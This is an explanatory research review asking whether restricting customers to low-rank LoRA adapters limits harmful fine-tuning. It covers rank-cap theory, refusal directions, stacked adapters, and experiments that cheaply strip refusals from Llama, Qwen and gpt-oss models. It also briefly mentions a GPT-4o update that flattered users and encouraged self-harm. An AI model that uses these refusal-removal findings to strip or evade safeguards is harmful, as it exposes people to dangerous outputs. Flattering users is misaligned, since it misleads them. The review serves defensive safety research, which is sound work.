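# Does restricting customization to low-rank adapters limit harmful fine-tuning?

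## Adapters, full fine-tuning and where a restriction can be enforced

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job. Many developers sell fine-tuning as a service or publish their models for customers to tune themselves. Some let customers train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the model's own weights stay unchanged. The usual way to make an adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, on purpose or by accident, which researchers call harmful fine-tuning. Whether an adapter-only restriction limits this depends first on who holds the model's weights, and then on what an adapter can do to the model.

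### Safety training, and why customers tune at all

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it no reason to refuse anything. Developers then train it further to make it useful and careful. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, pointed out that these techniques constrain how a model responds to a prompt and were not designed to withstand further training by someone else. Hosted services still rely on them. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for benchmarking defences, providers do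 not repeat the expensive feedback stage after a customer's run, and so implicitly assume that the refusals will survive it.

Customers fine-tune models because the alternative, putting instructions and worked examples in every prompt, costs more per query and often works less well. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, estimated that a prompt with *k* worked examples takes about *k* + 1 times as much computation to process as the query alone, because the model processes the examples again each time. Providers have a separate reason to prefer adapters, which is that they take less storage. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, calculated that a hundred customized versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, would take about 35 terabytes as full copies but about 354 gigabytes as one shared model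 with a hundred adapters. They designed LoRA to reduce storage and training compute, so any safety benefit would be a by-product.

### What each method can change

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the signals passing through each layer. Tuning methods differ in which of these numbers, if any, change during training.

Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, starting from the developer's version and producing a new set of the same size. A developer can instead freeze some layers and let training change the weights in the others without restriction. One baseline that Hu and colleagues cite trained only the last two layers of GPT-2.

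LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction beside selected matrices. Take a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Full fine-tuning could add to it any matrix of the same shape. LoRA allows only additions of the form $BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$, the rank, is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

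$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

The product $BA$ is as large as $W$, but it reduces each input to $r$ numbers before producing an output, so the update can change the matrix in at most $r$ independent directions. Training starts with $B$ at zero, which leaves the model unchanged, and adjusts only $A$ and $B$. Whoever controls the interface chooses the rank and which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues note that LoRA roughly recovers the freedom of full fine-tuning when it includes every matrix and $r$ is raised to the full rank. They also note that anyone who has the weights can permanently add $BA$ into $W$, leaving a matrix of the original shape with no separate adapter.

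IA3, designed by Liu and colleagues, learns scaling factors rather than matrices. These factors multiply some of the model's internal signals: the keys and values that the attention mechanism uses to relate words to one another, and the intermediate signals of each layer's feed-forward network. A factor above one strengthens a signal and a factor near zero mutes it, but IA3 cannot by itself mix one signal into another.

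Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few vectors in front of the user's text and trained only those. The vectors have the same numerical form as words inside the model, and the model processes them like a preamble, but they need not correspond to real words. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, puts the share of parameters trained this way at 0.002 per cent or less for two models of the T5 family.

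P-tuning refers to two rather different methods. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original version, in which a small auxiliary network generates the learned vectors during training. These vectors may sit among the words of a template as well as in front of them. The team also tuned the model's own weights in some tests, so an old result under this name does not always describe a frozen model. P-tuning v2, from *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021), keeps the model frozen and adds learned vectors at every layer, which gives them a more direct influence on the output. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) sorts the two into different families.

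The ranking from full fine-tuning down to prompt tuning is rough. P-tuning v2 trains 0.1 to 3 per cent as many parameters as the model contains, more than a small LoRA does. LoRA makes low-rank changes to many matrices, while layer selection allows any change to a few, so neither can make every change the other can.

### Attackers, careless customers, and what each can damage

Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. In Qi and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is allowed to tune a safety-trained model, through either public weights or a paid service, and designs the training data so that the tuned model no longer follows its safety rules. The attacker in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) also tries to hide the attack. They upload a dataset for an ordinary task in which a fraction *p* of the examples are harmful requests with compliant answers. They want the tuned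 model to still do the ordinary task well, so that anyone who checks only that task won't notice the loss of safety.

Other customers weaken the model's safety without meaning to. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and ends up with a tutor that produces harmful material unrelated to its lessons. They found that training on common, harmless datasets does weaken safety, though less than deliberate attacks do. *Antibody* (2026) uses one definition for deliberate and accidental cases, harmful data that a user adds "intentionally or unintentionally". That is convenient for designing a defence, but it leaves out customers whose data contain no harmful examples for a filter to find.

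Adapter limits affect adaptive attackers and careless customers very differently. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and will look for whatever the permitted method still allows, while a careless customer just uses the default. A narrow default could therefore reduce accidents while hardly slowing an attack, and an experiment on harmless data cannot establish what an attacker would achieve.

Harmful fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so that it hands over what it could already produce, or teach it dangerous knowledge and skills that it lacked. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested these separately on OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release. To remove refusals, they ran extra reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly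 zero, and with mild adjustment the model kept its general abilities. Raising its skill in biology took much more. The team used specialist datasets and training with a web browser, and assumed an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The resulting model still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model of the same year, on all but one of the team's own biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

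Removing a model's refusals and teaching it new harmful knowledge can look the same in test results. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, and after tuning it exceeded the human experts' score. Much of that gain came from knowledge the model already had. Wallace and colleagues attribute their biology gains in general partly to the loss of refusals and partly to new ability. An adapter may need far less capacity to remove refusals than to store a body of facts, so limiting the size of the update could plausibly hinder teaching without protecting refusals at all.

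### Three arrangements, and where "LoRA only" binds

If a developer publishes a model's weights and says in the documentation or licence that customers should adapt it only with LoRA, the restriction works only if customers choose to follow it. They have the full model on their own machines, and ordinary training software can update $W$ as well as $A$ and $B$. They can run full fine-tuning, raise the rank, or edit the weights directly. A licence term gives the developer a legal claim, but the developer must first learn of the breach, and it can't see training on a private machine.

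*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how little control developers keep after releasing a model's weights. Users can switch off any filter that ships with the model, and thousands of open text models already circulate in versions tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer also cannot take a release back. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after evaluators found that the April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI planned for this loss of control. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways in which a malicious party could modify the model, and the company ran its tests with its own best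 training tools rather than assuming that attackers would keep to a recommended method.

Developers can also try to train resistance into the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues report that the best such methods withstand several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when outside teams test them. Any protection this gives comes from the weights, not from the fine-tuning method that a licence recommends.

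In hosted fine-tuning, by contrast, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer uploads data and receives access to the result. When Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes over the data. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes similar limits in current services, where the adversary cannot change the model's architecture, loss function or optimization and can act only through the uploaded examples. The provider can therefore restrict customers to LoRA at a given rank. This restriction lasts only while the provider keeps the weights, because a customer who can download the tuned model in effect has open weights.

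A hosting provider can defend against harmful fine-tuning in ways other than choosing the method, and papers differ in how much control they assume it has. *Antibody* gives the provider full control over the fine-tuning process. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* allows it only to prepare the model beforehand, without access to the customer's data, and *Surgery* (2026) assumes that nobody can separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The last two assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. A company that trains on a customer's file can at least read it, and *Surgery* itself places the whole responsibility for safety on the provider, because the tuned model never leaves the provider's machines.

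The remaining arrangement is a sealed model on a phone or other device, which loads adapters but does not expose its own weights. Here too, "LoRA only" is a technical limit as long as the seal holds. The closest arrangement Casper and colleagues discuss is hardware locking, which ties a model to certified secure hardware. They doubt that it suits more than niche uses because it needs specialised equipment. Ordinary LoRA training also requires computing with the base model's weights, so a vendor that wants outside developers to make adapters has to run the training itself, build it into the device, or give those developers a copy of the model. Developers with a copy can do whatever they like to it, so the device then limits only what its owner can run on it, not what people can do with the model elsewhere.

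The sealed device and the hosted service also restrict different things. A host fixes the method and the loss function, so the customer chooses only the data and at most a few settings, such as the number of training passes. A device that accepts finished adapters may check their shape and origin, but the developer who trained them chose everything else, including data that the vendor never saw. A result from one setting applies to the other only if the attacker in the experiment had the same freedom as an attacker would have there.

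### How researchers score safety

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it answers with harmful content. A model can fail to refuse and still produce something vague, wrong or garbled, which lowers the refusal rate without raising the attack success rate.

The damage that an adapter appears to do depends on how a study counts refusals and which baseline it subtracts from. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, searched the answers for stock phrases of apology and refusal. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, their tuned model refused five times, or about 1 per cent. It also refused five times on 783 questions that they wrote with GPT-4's help, or 0.6 per cent, but the figure rose to 1.9 per cent when they added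 questions on copyright, a subject missing from the training data. For this second set a person also read every answer, and they reported the higher of the two counts. The original Llama 2-Chat models refused almost everything on AdvBench, but a simple change in the wording of the prompts, without any training, cut their refusals to between 35 and 55 per cent.

Most later work uses another model to judge answers. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. They reported both the average rating and the share of answers rated 5. Many half-helpful answers would raise the average but barely change the share. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 1,900 unsafe questions to each model and had three classifier models vote on whether each answer was unsafe. The vote agreed with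 human labels at 0.84 on a sample. If 0.84 is the share of matching verdicts, about one verdict in six differs from the human label. That error matters little when one model refuses nearly everything and another refuses almost nothing, but it could hide a gap of a few points between two tuning methods.

These judges score whether an answer complies and seems harmful, not whether it is correct, so a fluent but useless set of instructions can count as a successful attack. The biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran score correctness instead, so a model gets zero whether it refuses or lacks the knowledge.

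## Theory: what a low-rank update can and cannot change

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can cap the adapter rank its customers use. A low cap looks like a safety measure because it makes the adapter tiny compared with the model. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while the two matrices of a rank-$r$ adapter for it have $r \times (4096 + 4096) = 8192r$ parameters in total.

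| Rank | Parameters in the adapter | Share of the matrix's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.39% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

At rank 2,048, half the full rank, the adapter is as large as the matrix and LoRA saves nothing.

### Few directions, possibly large effects

The percentages in the table count the numbers that training adjusts, not the weights that change as a result. A rank-1 update is the product of a column $b$ and a row $a$, so the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ changes by $b_i a_j$. If no entry of $b$ or $a$ is zero, all 16.8 million weights change, but each row's change must be a multiple of $a$.

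For an input signal $x$, the rank-1 update adds

$$b\,(a \cdot x)$$

to the layer's output. The product $a \cdot x$ is a single number, which measures how strongly the pattern $a$ is present in the signal. The update then adds that multiple of the pattern $b$. Researchers call such a pattern a direction, because a list of 4,096 numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A rank-8 update can do this for eight pairs of patterns at once.

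Capping the rank of an update does not limit its size. Multiplying the vector $b$ in a rank-1 update by a thousand makes the update a thousand times larger, but its rank is still one. The cap also applies to each matrix separately. Adding a rank-1 adapter to four matrices in each of 32 layers gives 128 rank-1 updates, and each layer after the first operates on activations that the earlier layers' updates have already changed.

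The effect on behaviour depends on how the rest of the model uses the direction that changes. A rank-1 change can alter much of what the model does if later layers rely heavily on that direction, but an equally large change may not affect the answers if they hardly use it. The effect of a rank cap on harmful fine-tuning therefore depends on whether refusal relies on many directions or few.

### Why no cap on rank guarantees refusals

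In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They found that refusal depends on one direction in a model's activations, and that a rank-one change to the weights can suppress most of it. The argument against rank caps needs only this result and two facts about matrices.

A rank-1 adapter can represent any rank-1 change to the matrix it is applied to, since every rank-1 matrix is a column multiplied by a row. If the provider also restricts adapters to a few matrices, they may not be able to make a change that requires modifying others.

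A rank cap of $r$ also allows every lower rank. A customer with a rank-8 adapter can leave seven directions unused, so a cap of 8 or 64 allows every change that a cap of 1 allows. Only a cap of zero, which means no adapter, rules out rank-one changes.

Together, these points imply that a provider cannot guarantee that refusals survive fine-tuning by capping the adapter's rank. Lowering the cap from 64 to 8 to 1 rules out much of what an honest customer might want to teach the model, but still allows any rank-one change, including one that removes refusals. This does not show how often a customer's training would actually produce such a change.

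### If refusal has several directions

Later work has complicated the first premise. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found cones of them. A cone contains every blend of a few base directions in non-negative amounts, and each blend controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones. They also found directions that are independent in a stricter sense, so suppressing one does not change how strongly the other appears in the model's activations.

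The cones do not make a rank cap more effective, because a cone in which each direction controls refusal offers more rank-one changes to choose from. The independent directions could make it slightly more effective. In a small Gemma model, suppressing several of them together weakened refusals more than suppressing one, with diminishing returns. If a model's refusals survived until someone had suppressed five directions, a cap of 4 on each matrix would impose some restriction. A cap of 8 would not, and even with a cap of 4, an adapter could act on different directions in different layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found at most five such directions, but warn that other regions controlling refusal may remain undiscovered. An adapter might then have to suppress a handful of directions, or perhaps somewhat more, instead of one.

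Some of the extra directions seem to affect how a model refuses more than whether it does. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crimes to pointing out that a question is incomplete. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. When the team suppressed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Those remaining refusals don't matter to someone who wants harmful answers. The tests were small, with 200 prompts per intervention.

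Refusal directions are also low-dimensional across different types of input, though not strictly one-dimensional. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation among the directions for seven input types. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, reviews a 2025 result by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for recognising harm from the direction for refusing. Models can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. An update that removes refusals may therefore not need to erase what the model has learned about harm, which would probably take a larger change.

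Refusal is not necessarily low-dimensional. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced its low dimensionality partly to the training data, in which refusals tend to begin with the same few words. The relevant measure is stable rank, the sum of the squares of a matrix's strengths in its separate directions, divided by the square of the largest. It equals 1 when all the strength lies in one direction and $n$ when it is spread evenly over $n$ directions. For the matrix that records which word each training refusal opens with, Labunets proves that the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common opening. It is therefore 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied, the signals that separate harmful from harmless requests had a stable rank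 of only about 1 to 3.

Labunets then trained copies of that model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings. More variety gave a higher stable rank, and suppressing one direction removed fewer of the refusals. A developer might in this way spread refusal across enough directions that a rank cap would limit its removal. The experiment is far from showing this, because it used one small model and did not test trained adapters or changes to several directions at once. Labunets calls variety alone "unlikely a complete defense".

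### Installing refusals with an adapter

Two 2025 papers use LoRA to make models safer. If a small adapter is enough to teach a model to refuse, then a low-rank change must be able to control refusal.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, took three models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and refused harmful requests too rarely. They trained each model on harmful requests paired with refusals, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-1 adapters. Both methods made the models about equally safe. Full fine-tuning damaged their mathematics, science and coding abilities, while the adapters kept these close to their original levels. In the 14-billion-parameter model, raising the rank above 1 did not improve the balance between safety and reasoning, and adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well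 as adapting all 48.

Full fine-tuning of that same model changed most layers with a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100, but a rank-1 update reached comparable safety, so the higher rank was evidently unnecessary. The rank of a full fine-tuning update is therefore weak evidence of the rank it needed. Likewise, finding that a harmful fine-tuning run produced a high-rank update doesn't show that a low rank cap would have prevented the harm.

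Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, did much the same with three chat models and about 4,000 examples of jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. On one public set of jailbreaks, LoRA cut the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.3 to 0.45 per cent, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same examples cut the attack success rate to 0.05 per cent but lowered the knowledge score to 9.3, and the resulting models often refused harmless requests. LoRA did less well on Qwen2.5 7B, where 7.8 per cent of the attacks still succeeded. Mou and colleagues explain the mild side effects by arguing that the safety adapter changes directions largely separate from those the model already uses for its other work.

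That separation also helps an attacker. If a developer can add safety without disturbing the model's other abilities, an attacker can probably remove it without disturbing them. If the developer installed refusals by adding a low-rank matrix $BA$ to the weights, adding $-BA$ undoes the update exactly. Since $-BA$ has the same rank, any rank cap that permits the developer's update also permits its reversal. If the developer used full fine-tuning, an exact reversal would require a much higher rank, so the argument depends on the finding that a small part of the change produces most of the refusals.

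Both papers are weaker evidence about removal than about installation. Mou and colleagues started from chat models that already refused many requests, and reasoning models like those of Xue and Mirzasoleiman may keep traces of earlier safety training, so the adapters may have strengthened a behaviour that was partly there. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model without reasoning training, it no longer balanced safety and usefulness well. They attribute this to the model's simpler abilities, which in their theory tolerate less interference.

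### What the argument leaves open

Even if a harmful update exists within the rank cap, training may not find it. Arditi and colleagues established the single-direction result by studying the internals of open models, whereas the customer of a hosted service only supplies examples, and the optimizer adjusts the adapter to fit them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that, in a simplified linear model, this process reaches the best update that the rank allows, but language models are not linear and no such proof covers them. When the examples reward compliance with harmful requests, training would probably find a simple change that produces compliance, and the LoRA run by Lermen and colleagues shows that it can. Someone who holds the weights can set the adapter's values directly, without training.

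The theory is much less informative about careless customers, for whom any loss of refusals is a side effect. We can't infer how common that side effect is from the existence of a harmful rank-one change. A low cap on rank might reduce it by leaving less room for changes unrelated to the task. It might also push training towards broad changes that fit in few directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports one case in Qwen2.5 where broad misbehaviour after narrow training fell as the rank rose from 1 to 64.

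A rank cap also limits how many directions an update can change, but not which ones. It allows any rank-1 update, whether it affects the model's tone or its refusals. A provider could instead forbid changes along the few directions that carry refusal and allow changes along the rest. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, protecting five directions leaves 4,091 open, so this rule could give customers far more freedom than a cap of 8 and still block the change to refusals that the cap allows. The argument against rank caps does not apply to such rules, which later experiments test.

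Defenses that block changes along protected directions also have a theoretical difficulty. Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one of two refusal directions at right angles to each other, and the other weakened too in later layers, because the signal passes through non-linear steps on the way. So even if a provider blocks every change along a protected direction in one layer, a permitted change elsewhere may still weaken that direction in later layers.

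The last objection concerns knowledge the model lacks. Here a rank cap has better theoretical support. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, again in their linear model, consider an adapter of rank $r$ learning a task of intrinsic dimension $D$, which is the stable rank of the change that the task requires. If $D$ is larger than $r$, the error $L$ that remains on the new task satisfies

$$L \;\geq\; C\left(1 - \frac{r}{D}\right),$$

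where $C$ is roughly the error before any training. With $D = 100$, a rank-8 adapter keeps at least 92 per cent of the original error and a rank-64 adapter at least 36 per cent. If refusal is a task with $D$ close to 1, the bound almost vanishes at rank 1, which gives a formal reason to expect that a cap would hinder teaching more than it protects refusals.

Whether dangerous knowledge is high-dimensional in this sense is an open question. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, a company that releases open-weight models and sells fine-tuning, hypothesizes that much of the biology that matters consists of particular protocols, conditions and reagents, which a model learns from specific documents rather than working out by general reasoning. Even if the hypothesis is right, the bound describes a single linear map, while a real adapter acts on many matrices in many layers. A rank-8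 adapter on 100 matrices of the size above has about 6.5 million parameters in which to store information. The bound gives a reason to expect a limit, but it does not determine where that limit falls for a real model.

Thinking Machines' own tests illustrate why the two kinds of harm need separate answers. The company fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and concluded that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in open weights, because customers can strip out safety training. But removing the refusals did not supply any missing knowledge, and the compliant versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models offered.

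### Stacked adapters and the real cap

A cap on rank usually applies to one adapter. Customers may be able to use several, one after another or side by side. If a service lets a customer begin a new fine-tuning job from the result of the previous one, the changes add up:

$$B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_kA_k .$$

Placing the $B$ matrices side by side and stacking the $A$ matrices turns this sum into a single product with inner width $kr$, where $k$ is the number of adapters and $r$ the rank of each, so the total can reach rank $kr$. Eight successive jobs at rank 8 can produce an update of rank 64, and 512 jobs could in principle reach the full rank of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

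The total need not climb that high, because later adapters may change the same directions as earlier ones. In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained an adapter, merged it into the weights and started a fresh one. In a model of 350 million parameters, the accumulated change was spread over many more directions than in a single LoRA run and looked closer to full training. In a smaller model, restarting alone brought no gain. The improvement came when they also cleared most of the optimizer's memory of earlier steps, which otherwise tended to push each new adapter the same way as the last, and gradually raised the learning rate again after each restart. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that merging and restarting does not guarantee a higher rank.

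Adapters can also run in parallel. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the layer adds a weighted sum of the adapters' outputs. The combined update again has rank at most $kr$. Counting parameters would not catch every increase in rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes a method that arranges many small adapters to raise the rank from $r$ to $kr$ without adding trained parameters.

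To enforce its stated cap, a provider has to count the rank of everything added since the original model. It could also compress several adapters into one whose rank stays within $r$, and *Compress then Merge* (2026) studies ways to do this without further data. When the combined change needs more than $r$ directions, compression has to discard part of it, but the procedure doesn't single out the harmful part. A harmful change that needs only one direction can survive compression to any rank.

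Stacking adapters therefore makes little difference to removing refusals, since the first rank-1 adapter may already be enough. It matters more for teaching a model new material, because if a rank cap does limit how much a customer can add, a service that accepts repeated jobs on the same model limits only the amount added per job.

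## Experiments that remove safety training through LoRA

Even if a low-rank change can remove refusals, ordinary training might not find it. Since 2023, several teams have tested whether it does by fine-tuning safety-trained models through LoRA on harmful examples, and refusal rates have usually fallen sharply. The results are hard to compare directly because the teams used different data, models, and thresholds for counting safety as lost.

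### The first demonstrations

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests, using three sizes of Meta's open chat model, Llama 2-Chat, and Mistral's open model, Mixtral. The largest Llama, with 70 billion parameters, was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. The team automatically generated harmful requests with compliant answers and fine-tuned the models on them. Generating the data and renting one GPU cost less than $200.

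LoRA is the main reason one GPU was enough. Because LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, the training software can quantize them, which means storing them at reduced precision. The 70B model takes up 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight and at least 35 at 4 bits. Full fine-tuning normally keeps the weights at higher precision and stores several more numbers for each one. Someone who has the weights therefore has a good reason to choose LoRA even without a restriction, and a developer who asks customers to use only LoRA still leaves them one of the cheapest ways to remove refusals.

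Before training, the 70B model refused 744 of the team's own 783 questions, or 95 per cent. Afterwards it refused five, with no more than two in any of the seven subject areas. It also declined only about 12 of 103 copyright requests, although the training data didn't cover copyright. This seems to fit a general weakening of refusal better than the model learning answers subject by subject, although many of the copyright requests were fairly harmless to begin with.

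The tuned models scored about the same as before on two general tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the 70B model went from 0.62 to 0.63. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, it went from 0.82 to 0.83. Mixtral lost about 0.7 of a percentage point on each. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they don't measure whether the models still write good answers of their own.

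Lermen and colleagues withheld their dataset and exact method to make the attack harder to copy. They also did not report the rank of the adapters or the number of training steps, so their experiment is good evidence of how little the attack costs but does not show how small an adapter would be enough. They suggested that future work might at least guarantee that a model resists LoRA "up to a certain rank".

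In the same year, Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, and their attack also worked on Llama 2-Chat 7B. The attacks need only 10 to 100 examples, according to their project page. The GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence about LoRA specifically, because OpenAI controlled which weights changed, but it does show that keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. According to a 2024 policy brief on the work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

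### How many training steps it takes

A common claim about this research is that a few hundred training steps are enough to remove a model's refusals. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights are updated once. The two studies below that counted steps for LoRA attacks report figures from 5 to 580 steps.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report the lowest numbers in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a software package for measuring what a model will do once someone has removed its safeguards. They trained rank-64 adapters for every model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, stopping when further training no longer helped.

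In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a defence meant to slow harmful training, using undefended runs as the comparison. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models of 2025, with rank-8 adapters. Its safeguards could disappear in as few as 70 steps with LoRA in a single layer. The undefended runs in their main results, with adapters in three layers, took longer, averaging 193 to 580 steps depending on the size of each update.

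| Model | Adapter | Steps | Examples processed, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B to 72B | rank 64 | 5 to 7 | up to 112 |
| Llama 3 family, 1B to 405B | rank 64 | 8 to 24 | up to 384 |
| gpt-oss-20b, one layer | rank 8 | 70 | about 420 |
| gpt-oss-20b, three layers | rank 8 | 193 to 580 | about 1,160 to 3,480 |

The last column multiplies steps by batch size, which was 16 for Dombrowski and colleagues and 6 for Rosati and colleagues. By this count, the 70-step attack processed about as many examples as the longest Llama run. "A few hundred steps" is about right for the slower gpt-oss runs but more than ten times too high for most of the others. That figure better fits the best of the tamper-resistant models that Casper and colleagues describe.

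The remaining difference probably comes partly from the data. Dombrowski and colleagues wrote a small set of high-quality compliant answers, while Rosati and colleagues drew their examples from BeaverTails, a large public collection of harmful questions and answers. Their stopping rules also differed. Rosati and colleagues stopped a run once a small classifier judged more than 60 per cent of 64 test answers harmful, a much weaker standard than the refusal rate of about 1 per cent that Lermen and colleagues reached. With only 64 questions, a measured 60 per cent also has a standard error of about six points.

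The classifier can also mistake repetitive or garbled text for harmful text. To catch this, Rosati and colleagues tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary writing, and treated a doubling as collapse. Perplexity did not double in the undefended gpt-oss runs. The 70-step result is still best read as the fast end of their results, since the same model took several times as long in the runs they tabulated.

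Limiting the number of training steps as well as the rank looks unpromising, given these figures. In Dombrowski and colleagues' setup, one pass through 1,000 ordinary examples takes 62 steps. A provider that allowed an honest customer this much training would also allow enough steps for every attack in the first two rows of the table, and nearly enough for the fastest attack on gpt-oss-20b.

Restricting an adapter to one layer would not necessarily preserve refusals, because a rank-8 adapter in a single layer was enough to undermine them in this experiment. However, the researchers chose that layer, and a provider could choose a different one or protect the layers that matter most for refusal.

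Another defence paper, *RefusalGuard* (2026), reports similar damage in its undefended comparison runs. After harmful LoRA training, the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B was between 72 and 79 per cent on three sets of harmful requests, and the safety of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed in the same way. The researchers had a reason to want a weak baseline, since it makes their defence look better, but their figures are in line with those of Dombrowski and colleagues.

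### Larger models and dangerous capability

The harm a model can do once it stops refusing is limited by what it knows. Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure compliance and knowledge together across models of very different sizes. They asked each model 283 questions about biological weapons and had an automated judge decide whether it complied, which gave an attack success rate. They tested the model's knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They multiplied the two scores and called the product effective dangerous capability.

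The table gives the biology results for the Llama models before and after LoRA training on the 51 harmful examples. The products are calculated from the team's published figures, which are rounded.

| Llama model | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Knowledge score after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2% | 58% | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3B | 3% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
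| 8B | 0% | 73% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 18% | 78% | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405B | 3% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The product roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest because the larger models know more and complied more often after training. The knowledge scores hardly changed during training, and the 405B model scored 0.85 before and after. The adapters therefore gave access to knowledge the models already had and taught them no measurable biology.

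The pattern is less regular in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The two smallest complied with about three quarters of the biology questions before any tuning, so there was little safety to remove. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, complied less often after tuning. The product after training was nearly flat from 7B to 72B, at 0.74, 0.78 and 0.77. Larger models showed a wider gap than small ones overall, but Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two families are too few to establish a general rule.

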